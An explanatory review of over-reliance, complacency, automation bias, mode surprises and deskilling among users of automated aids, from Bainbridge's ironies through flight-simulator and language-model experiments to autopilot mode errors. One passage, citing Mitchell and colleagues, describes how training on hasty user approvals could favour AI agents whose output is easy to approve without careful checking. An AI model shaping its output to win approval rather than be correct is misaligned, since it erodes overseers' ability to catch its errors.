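# Over-reliance, automation surprise and deskilling among users of automated decision aids

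## Terms and the basic problem of checking an automated aid

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, a warning, a score or a draft, or that carries out a task under that person's supervision. Examples include autopilots, programs that mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, risk scores given to judges before bail hearings, and coding agents that write software on request. Employers and regulators usually keep a person in place to notice and correct the aid's errors before they do harm. This arrangement is called human oversight, a term that now has a specific legal meaning in European law. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have argued since at least the early 1980s that this job is much harder than it looks.

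A word processor with a spelling checker illustrates the problems of relying on an automated aid. Suppose a clerk types "form" for "from" in a letter. The checker doesn't flag it, since both are words, and she sends the letter uncorrected. This is an omission error, in which the user misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In the next letter, the checker suggests replacing a customer's unusual surname with a common noun, and she accepts. This is a commission error, in which the user does the wrong thing because the aid recommended it. Later she has an automation surprise when she accidentally presses the Insert key, which switches the program from inserting text to typing over it, and her correction erases the rest of the line. After some years of using the checker, she can no longer spell "accommodate" without it, which is an example of deskilling.

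### Telling the terms apart

Reliance is acting on what the aid recommends or does, whatever the person believes about it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Trust only partly determines reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. A clerk may think little of her spelling checker and still accept everything it proposes at the end of the working day. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. *Trust Us*, a paper on these two much-cited definitions, connects them by supposing that this willingness results from weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. On either definition, a questionnaire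 about trust cannot replace a record of what people did.

Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong and the person could have known or found out. Under-reliance means overruling or ignoring it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called the first misuse, and the companion term for the second is disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

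Many researchers define over-reliance without requiring that the person could have known the advice was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead uses the answer the person would have reached alone as the standard, so following poor advice is a fault only if the person would have done better without it. Whether the person could have known matters because it helps show what to fix. A traveller in a strange city who follows a wrong direction on her phone may have had no better idea and no way to get one, in which case the map needs fixing rather than her behaviour.

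Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its known error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. A clerk who uses an automated checker and stops rereading her letters is complacent, at least if the letters matter. If she rereads a letter, sees the surname on the customer's file and still accepts the checker's proposed change, she shows automation bias. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, makes a similar distinction, tying complacency to advice that fails to appear and automation bias to advice that is wrong. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the laboratory experiments, attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias, and concludes that complacency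 and bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. A missed error does not prove complacency, because someone who seldom checks an aid that seldom fails, in work where failure does little harm, may be dividing her time sensibly and have had bad luck.

An automation surprise is an event in which the system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do what the user expected. The system need not be faulty. The Insert key worked as the manufacturer intended, and the clerk's typing was a mode error, an action that was right for the mode she thought was active but wrong for the one that was. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace such events in airliners to a gap between what the crew thinks the automation is set up to do and what it is actually set up to do. When they put the problem to designers,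 one common reply was that the system had "performed as designed". That can be true even when the system surprises its users. A malfunction, such as a broken part or a program crash, is a different sort of event, but it becomes an automation surprise when it stays hidden. If a clear alarm goes off at once, the user knows what she has lost and can act on it.

Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance caused by using an aid. Never-skilling is failure to acquire a skill because an aid did the work during training. A researcher can detect deskilling by testing the same people without the aid before they start using it and again some time later. Detecting never-skilling requires a comparison group that trained without the aid, because trainees who never learned the skill have no earlier level to fall from. An employer who looks only for decline will therefore miss the problem. Refresher courses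 don't suit these trainees either, because such courses are meant for people who once had the skill.

### Four outcomes, and why agreement is a poor measure

Whenever an aid gives advice, the advice is right or wrong, and the person follows it or overrules it. Let *p* be the aid's accuracy, *a* the share of right advice that the person overrules, and *b* the share of wrong advice that the person overrules. For a decision with only two possible answers, the four outcomes and their shares of all cases are these:

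| | Person follows the advice | Person overrules the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance, right result: *p*(1 − *a*) | Under-reliance, wrong result: *pa* |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance if the person could have known, wrong result: (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) | Error caught, right result: (1 − *p*)*b* |

An organisation that logs only how often its staff agree with an aid can't tell whether they followed good advice or bad. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the aid is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Take 300 cases, in 200 of which the advice is right. If the staff overrule exactly the 100 wrong recommendations, they get everything right. If they overrule 100 of the right ones and follow all the wrong ones, they score 33.3%. The agreement rate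 is the same either way. The range is narrower with a better aid, but 90% agreement with an aid that is 90% accurate can still go with any joint accuracy from 80% to 100%. Even very high agreement doesn't prove over-reliance, since people who agree 99% of the time with an aid that is right 99% of the time may be overruling only its mistakes.

A user who agrees with an aid has not relied on it if she had already reached the same answer on her own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records a first decision before participants see the advice, and counts only the cases in which the two differ. Over-reliance then means switching from a correct first decision to follow wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does the same for datasets that include a first decision; for the others, it estimates acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. Asking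 for a first decision may well change how much people rely on the aid. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this step as a safeguard, because people agree more readily with a system's decision when they see it before forming their own. A laboratory study that measures reliance this way could find less over-reliance than occurs in an office where the aid's answer is on the screen from the start.

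Reported rates vary widely. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with the help of two AI systems. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started out correct, but in more than 10% when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed participants the AI model's two leading candidates for 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was correct and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. Because there is no general human rate of over-reliance, one has to measure *a* and *b* for the people, the aid and the task at hand.

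### When a check improves on the aid

The right results are in two cells of the table, so joint accuracy is

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The pair does better than the aid alone if this is greater than *p*. Subtracting *p* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*b* > *pa*, which means simply that the person must catch more errors than she introduces. Rearranged, the condition is

*b*/*a* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

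If the aid is 90% accurate, the person must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 99% accuracy, the person must be more than 99 times as likely to do so.

Suppose an aid is 90% accurate and its supervisor overrules 5% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. Over 1,000 decisions, the aid is right 900 times, and she changes 45 of those answers to wrong ones. It is wrong 100 times, and she corrects 40. Together they get 895 right, or 89.5%, slightly worse than the aid alone, even though she is eight times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the aid were 99% accurate and she overruled it at the same rates, then over 10,000 decisions she would change 495 right answers to wrong ones and correct 40 errors, leaving the pair 94.45% accurate. The pair would be more accurate than before, but her checking would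 lower accuracy by 4.55 percentage points rather than 0.5. Even a supervisor who caught every error of this aid would improve accuracy only if she overruled fewer than about one in a hundred of its right recommendations.

A person who is less accurate than the aid therefore cannot help by overruling it whenever she disagrees. In a decision with two options, this is the same as ignoring the aid, so the pair is exactly as accurate as she is alone. She can still help by overruling it only when she has information that the aid lacks, such as the customer's file with the surname on it.

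*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers don't measure over-reliance and instead ask whether a person does better with the aid than without it. If the supervisor in the first example scores 80% unaided, then 89.5% with the aid is a good result by that test. This is a reason to install the aid, but it doesn't show that the check is useful.

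With more than two possible answers, the condition is stricter because a person who rejects a wrong answer may still not find the right one. If *c* is the chance that a person who rejects wrong advice then gets the answer right, the corrected errors fall to (1 − *p*)*bc* and the required ratio rises to *p*/((1 − *p*)*c*). In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who rejected an incorrect suggestion were right 28.9% of the time. The questions were hard, but if the same figure held for a 90% accurate aid, the ratio would have to exceed about 31 instead of 9.

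Accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad, and they seldom are. Take an aid that clears luggage at an airport, and let 99% of its "clear" recommendations be right. Overruling a right one costs a few minutes of hand searching. Following a wrong one lets a forbidden item on board. The condition for a worthwhile check becomes

*b*/*a* > (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × (cost of overruling right advice ÷ cost of following wrong advice).

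An inspector with the habits described above makes 495 needless searches in 10,000 bags and stops 40 forbidden items. She lowers accuracy by four and a half percentage points. Leaving her wages aside, she is still worth employing if letting one item through is more than about 12.4 times as bad as searching one bag needlessly. But when the aid recommends stopping a bag, overruling it can let an item through, so the greater harm of a missed item counts against her. An employer might sensibly let her overrule the aid only when it recommends clearing a bag.

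### Bainbridge's ironies

So far *a* and *b* have been fixed numbers, but in a real workplace they shift as the aid improves. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that they shift the wrong way. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

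She starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates the tasks he knows how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that may have no planned support. The operator's two main duties are to check that the automatic system is working and, when it isn't, to take over or call someone who can.

To show why monitoring automation is hard, Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an operator who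 stayed attentive would face what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator, on more variables and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear what that judgement is worth.

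Taking over from the automation is worse. Skilled operators bring a process to a new level with few actions and no overshoot, while inexperienced ones send it swinging around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. A supervisor who must step in at once also does not know what the plant has been doing in the last half hour. Bainbridge observes that manual operators would come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but the supervisor has no time to do this. He is out of the loop, meaning that he no longer follows the situation closely enough to take over well. Unlike deskilling, this can happen to a highly trained operator after one dull afternoon, and he can recover in minutes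 by catching up, whereas lost skill takes practice to restore. Both problems are especially serious during a take-over, because it usually means that something unusual has gone wrong and the task demands more skill than normal.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Managers still tend to resist this conclusion. She also reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned by doing the work manually, which later generations could not be expected to have. This concern, for which she had no measurements, describes what is now called never-skilling.

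The remedies have their own drawbacks. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on simulators, but unforeseen faults can't be simulated. Staging extra failures to keep people alert would teach them to distrust the system. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply the word irony to the discipline's standard remedies, including training, procedures and design, which may increase the problem they are meant to reduce.

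It is unclear how far the argument extends. The half-hour limit applies to sources on which almost nothing happens, whereas an aid that errs once in ten cases gives its user frequent errors to notice. Some of the studies that Bainbridge reviews favour automation. In one, pilots in a complex cockpit simulator achieved better overall control with the autopilot. In another, pilots using it reported planning further ahead during aircraft emergencies, presumably because they did not have to fly by hand. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless think that the argument applies fully to AI agents, which carry out long chains of steps faster than a user can review them. They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train the next system on it, so hasty approvals could favour systems whose output is easy to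 approve without careful checking. Critics reply that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. However, much of their evidence on agents still comes from self-reports and early studies.

Understanding what happens in a given workplace takes evidence as well as arithmetic and argument. We need to find out why people follow an aid when it is wrong, because someone who has no time to check needs different help from someone who never thought of checking. We also need to find out why the system's behaviour surprises them even when every part of it works, and whether their skill and habit of checking survive years of using an aid that is nearly always right.

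## Laboratory experiments on following and monitoring an aid

When an aid gives a wrong recommendation in a workplace, time pressure, other duties and years of habit are usually present too, so it is hard to tell which of them made someone follow it. Experimenters can vary these factors one at a time and choose when the aid fails. Much of the early work used simulated flight, and NASA was among the sponsors.

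### Watching automation that seldom fails

Research on automation complacency largely starts from an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with more detail on the set-up. Twenty-four adults each did three tasks at once on a screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges showing temperature and pressure. A computer program also monitored the gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer shifted from its normal position. Most of the time the program detected the shift, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant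 had to spot the shift and press a key. If the participant also missed it, the fault disappeared after ten seconds.

For half the participants, the program's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected participants in the constant condition to form an opinion of the program early and stop reconsidering it. They told all participants to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks, but also warned them that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

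The groups did about equally well in the first block but then diverged. After the fourth block, people whose program varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose program had constant reliability caught only about a third. When the experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up. The better monitors did not do worse on their other tasks, since the groups' tracking and fuel scores did not differ significantly. When Parasuraman and colleagues had people watch only the gauges, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Evidently people could do the job, but they did it poorly when they also had other tasks and the program's reliability stayed constant.

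Within the constant-reliability group, people whose program missed seven faults per block did no better than people whose program missed two, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. This counts against the simple explanation that people monitor badly because there are too few faults to find, although each subgroup probably had only about six people. The experiment also doesn't offer designers an easy remedy, since few employers would make a good aid less reliable every ten minutes to keep the person monitoring it attentive.

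### Omission and commission errors in simulated flight

The gauge program never recommended anything, so its users could make only omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for both omission errors and commission errors, in which users follow a wrong recommendation. Eighty students flew a simple simulated flight, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Students with the aid learned beforehand that it was very reliable but not perfect and that the other instruments were always right. They still failed to respond correctly to 41% of the events that the aid did not announce, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

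The group without an aid had no false recommendations to follow, so the 65% has no direct counterpart. An earlier experiment, by Mosier and colleagues in 1992, allows a comparison. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts that pilots faced a simulated engine fire and a checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. With an automated checklist, 75% shut it down, compared with 25% with a traditional one, so automation tripled the rate of a mistake that some pilots evidently make without it.

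In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then studied 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator with computerised instruments. Some commands failed to load properly without any warning, and the pilots missed about 55% of these failures. Later a message falsely reported an engine fire while the engine's other instruments read normal. Nearly all the pilots who received the message shut the engine down, and many of them afterwards remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there. The more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

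These numbers measure what happens when an aid fails, and the experimenters made it fail far more often than a certified aircraft system does. An airline can't use them to judge whether its crews are safer with the automation or without it. The pilot study varied what the pilots were accountable for, not whether they had automation, so one can't attribute the whole 55% to the aid. The students' 38-point rise in missed events, however, came from a comparison with people who did the same job unaided.

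### Why checking declines

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains both kinds of error through attention. A person with several tasks has to give something less attention, and an aid that has been working well seems the safest choice. If she skips a check and nothing bad happens, she is likely to check less next time. High workload starts this decline in checking, and a record of reliability speeds it up. Noticing a failure tends to make her check more.

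The 1993 task shows that there may be little to stop over-reliance. If a participant overlooked a fault, it corrected itself after ten seconds, and the green light stayed on throughout. Someone who was looking at the fuel tanks would never learn that she had missed the fault, so the program would seem more reliable the less she watched it. Many workplaces also give little feedback about missed faults. An inspector who passes a bad part, for example, may not hear about it for months, if at all.

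Verifying an aid's output can add to users' load, as competing tasks do. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, cites earlier work by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias among people with a single task. The harder the aid's output was to verify, the more readily they trusted it. This is consistent with the gauge-only result of 1993, because a glance is enough to check a gauge. A reader checking a long summary must find and read the documents behind it, which can overload her even if she has nothing else to do.

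Making people accountable has had mixed results. In the 1998 study, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds than students who had to answer for other aspects of the task. Perhaps the pilots learned nothing new from the instruction, since an airline captain already knows that she is responsible for the aircraft.

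In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that students working in pairs were as likely as students working alone to miss events and to follow false recommendations. If two people each independently missed 41% of unannounced events, both would miss the same event only about 17% of the time. But the members of a pair see the same display and are falsely reassured by it in the same way, and each may leave the checking to the other. In the same experiment, training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means eliminate, but this training did reduce commission errors.

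In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them experienced failures of the aid during training, while the others only learned that failures could occur. The researchers measured checking directly, by recording which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis, instead of inferring it from missed faults. People who had experienced failures checked significantly more than those who had only learned about them. But nobody checked everything they should have, and some still accepted a false diagnosis later.

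### How often a rational monitor would look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to much of this research in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), because even someone who divides attention perfectly among three tasks will miss some faults. To claim complacency, a researcher must work out how often a rational monitor would look, given the failure rate and the costs, and show that people look less often. Low detection rates, the main evidence in 1993, don't show that people looked less often than they should have.

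The 1993 set-up allows a rough calculation of this standard. Suppose a participant looks at all four gauges once every *T* seconds. A fault stays visible for ten seconds, so if *T* is ten or more, she catches this share of the faults that the program misses:

10/*T*.

Looking at the gauges every 12.5 seconds catches 80% of faults, and looking every 30 seconds catches a third. With a program that misses two faults in ten minutes, each look has a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. With a program that misses seven, the chance is about 1 in 9. If catching a fault outweighs the tracking and fuel errors caused by 30 looks, the user should look every ten seconds with either program. If it doesn't outweigh the errors caused by about nine looks, she should ignore the gauges with either program. The program's reliability changes what she should do only when the value of catching a fault is between these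 two levels.

The experimenters never told participants what a caught fault was worth, so by Moray and Inagaki's standard we can't say that catching a third was too few. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, assigned costs to the way people divided their attention in a flight simulation of this type. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse as they got used to the automation. The paper therefore rejects complacency as the explanation for their poor monitoring.

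Even so, the objection does not refute the 1993 result. The two groups' programs failed equally often on average, 4.5 times per block, and everyone received the same instructions. A difference in what was rational can't easily explain why one group caught more than twice as many faults, especially when the extra vigilance did not measurably worsen performance on the other tasks. It also makes no sense for someone whose program misses seven faults in every block to watch less closely than someone whose program misses seven in alternate blocks.

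People whose program had constant reliability watched it too little, or at least less well than they could have with no visible downside. Whether they were complacent depends on what they knew about its error rate, and they had heard only that it was not completely reliable. Because the faults they overlooked left no trace, they may have believed that it rarely failed. An employer could correct this belief by telling people the error rate and showing them the faults they had missed, but better information would not help people who knew the rate and still didn't look.

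### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows an aid, or takes the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well, without consulting accessible evidence to the contrary. In strong automation bias, the person has attended to that evidence and still follows the aid. They count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the job requires could recognise it as contradictory by making a full effort. A supervisor whose workload makes checking impossible shows neither type, and the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

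The distinction reflects two earlier explanations. Skitka and colleagues thought that people use automation to save mental effort, which fits the weak type. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to too much trust in the system, which allows for the strong type as well. Skitka's group found some support for each. A belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted who would follow a wrong recommendation when all the evidence was visible and easy to check, but it mattered much less than attention and effort when the evidence was harder to obtain.

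Jovchevski and colleagues take their main example of the strong type from a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. In it, 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they abandoned their own assessment in favour of the system's. This improved the result 29 times and replaced a correct first assessment with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all assisted estimates. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

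In a game that Klingbeil and colleagues reported in 2024, each player saw a partner's record of past choices, judged whether the partner was likely to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who thought the partner very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that the experimenters labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The players had already judged the evidence for themselves, so a failure to check it cannot explain why they changed their minds.

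A reviewer of the paper objected that a pathologist who is unsure of her own estimate and has had good experience with the system may be rational to defer to it, in which case deferring isn't a bias. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, however confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident about it. The AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that its data contain too few people with irregular incomes, but he defers to it because it has usually been right. They argue that if the decision turns out wrong, it was biased.

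The example is convincing because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. Without such a reason, a wrong result is weak evidence of over-reliance, since even sensible deference to a better judge sometimes leads to errors. The pathologists' reversals were wrong only slightly more often than right, 38 times to 29, and a somewhat more accurate system could have made most of them right even if the pathologists had behaved the same way.

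Some errors fall between the two types. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, concluded from experiments with a simulated plant that people who accepted a false diagnosis could have done so in any of three ways. They might have failed to open all the relevant readings, discounted readings that contradicted the aid, or looked at the right readings without taking them in. In the third case, a log of the person's actions would look like a thorough check, but the person would not have knowingly dismissed any reading. Requiring staff to open every reading would deal with the first problem but might not help with the other two.

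### When people abandon an algorithm, and when they prefer it

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people can also rely on a machine too little. Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course, and a statistical model made the same forecasts. Some participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the real results before everyone chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Participants tolerated the model's errors less than their own, although the model's were smaller, and those who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform them.

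Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported a preference for algorithms in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, received advice and could then revise it. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

Someone who first estimates 70 kilograms, sees advice of 80 and settles on 75 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

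Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with another human adviser, and their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues compared an algorithm with the participant's own judgement, after some participants had seen it err. When Logg's team also made people choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who gave the advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Whether people show aversion or appreciation therefore seems to depend much more on whether they have seen the algorithm err and whose judgement they would otherwise use than on their feelings about machines in general.

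In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, which it attributes more to overconfidence in their own judgement than to a low opinion of the AI. The same people also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so people can undervalue an aid's advice and still let it replace some of their own effort. Errors do not always destroy trust in an aid. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, people who heard why an aid might err trusted it more, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

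Seeing an aid fail also made the plant operators in Bahner's experiment check more, which improved their work because they could test a doubtful diagnosis against the readings. The forecasters in Dietvorst's experiments reacted in much the same way but did worse, because their only alternative to the model was their own forecast, which is usually less accurate. However careful they are, forecasters cannot tell in advance which of the model's predictions is wrong.

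### Experiments with language models

Unlike the aids of the 1990s, language models usually give reasons with their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which adding an explanation made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether or not they were correct. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

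Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that showing people who were checking facts an AI's verdict, explanation and confidence also led them to over-rely on it. Showing them only the search results and evidence worked better, presumably because they then had to reach the verdict themselves.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) extended this work from fact-checking to a broader set of tasks, including reading long texts and detecting deception, to test whether people and a model could do better together than either alone. On the 122 questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, showing people its two suggested answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had right and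 by 5.3 points on those it had wrong, though the smaller gain could easily have been chance.

This comes to about eight more correct answers on the 46 questions the model had right, and about four more on the 76 it had wrong. With numbers this small, the lack of a significant gain does not prove that there was none. Still, people gained least on the questions the model had wrong, where a human check would have been most useful. The second answer on the screen gave people an alternative when the first was wrong, but they tended to fix on the first and discount the second even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, they used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

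A human check could have added little in any case, because the model was wrong and unaided people were right on only 8.9% of the larger set of questions. The researchers tried to find these questions by comparing the model's confidence with people's and using whichever answer seemed safer. This raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to establish such a gain. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed checking. All the participants were lay people recruited online, and specialists might well have caught more of the model's errors on the scientific questions.

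The researchers also split each question into smaller ones and asked people only about those on which the model was unsure. This did not produce the same lopsided gains. The authors attribute this to participants not seeing the model's answers, but their method description says participants saw its proposed answers to the smaller questions. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, fell by 41.7 on graduate-level science questions, and did not change on the three deception tasks. For the deception tasks, the model had based the smaller questions on the topics of the conversations, such as gardening advice, and none was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

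## Autopilot surprises in airline cockpits

Participants in the laboratory experiments made errors because the aid missed a fault or gave bad advice. Airline crews have also crashed aircraft whose automation was working as designed, because they thought it was in one mode when it was in another. An airliner's autopilot has many modes, each with a different set of rules for flying the aircraft.

### How modes work and change

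A mode determines what the autopilot controls and what target it aims for. On the Boeing 737-300 in vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs or descends at a rate the pilot chose, such as 1,000 feet per minute. In level change mode, it holds a chosen airspeed on the way to the new altitude and climbs or descends at whatever rate results. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, has its own modes, so several modes are usually active at once.

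Pilots select modes and targets in two places. They use a panel of knobs and buttons to set single targets, such as a heading or an altitude. They use a keyboard with a small screen to enter a whole route, including speeds and altitudes for each stage, which the flight management system can follow without further input. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways to change altitude with such a system.

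Abbreviations on the display in front of each pilot show the active modes. The modes change when the pilot presses a button, but also when the aircraft reaches a target. When it levels off at a chosen altitude, the climb mode gives way to one that holds the altitude, and the pilot must select a climb mode again before going higher. As a protection, the 737-300 also switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode if the pilot has selected a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range. The rate of climb can then change sharply although nobody has touched anything. A pilot who isn't expecting a mode change has little reason to look at the abbreviations then.

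A pilot can also change a mode as a side effect of doing something else. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had entered a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the autopilot holds the airspeed by lowering the nose, and any altitude limits in the planned route no longer apply. Pilots normally select this mode by pulling a knob, but it also comes on if they choose a lower altitude when the aircraft is within 200 feet of the previous target and already levelling off. The pilot apparently did this without realising how close he was to the previous target. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

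Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes a similar event during a go-around, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. The aircraft was levelling off near 3,000 feet when the crew raised the selected altitude to 5,000. This switched the autopilot to vertical speed mode, which used a target left over from before the go-around. Instead of climbing, the aircraft began to descend, reaching 2,600 feet per minute. The crew pulled back on the sidestick, stopped the descent 1,400 feet above the ground and later re-engaged the autopilot for a second approach.

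Pilots get little practice at go-arounds. In a survey of 831 pilots at French and British airlines, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, 54% had flown fewer than nine in their airline careers. Sixty per cent said they had had difficulties with them, most often in managing the vertical path or the automation.

### The Sarter and Woods studies

In the late 1980s, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener found that the automation still surprised about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft. He summed up their most common questions as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, investigated what prompted these questions.

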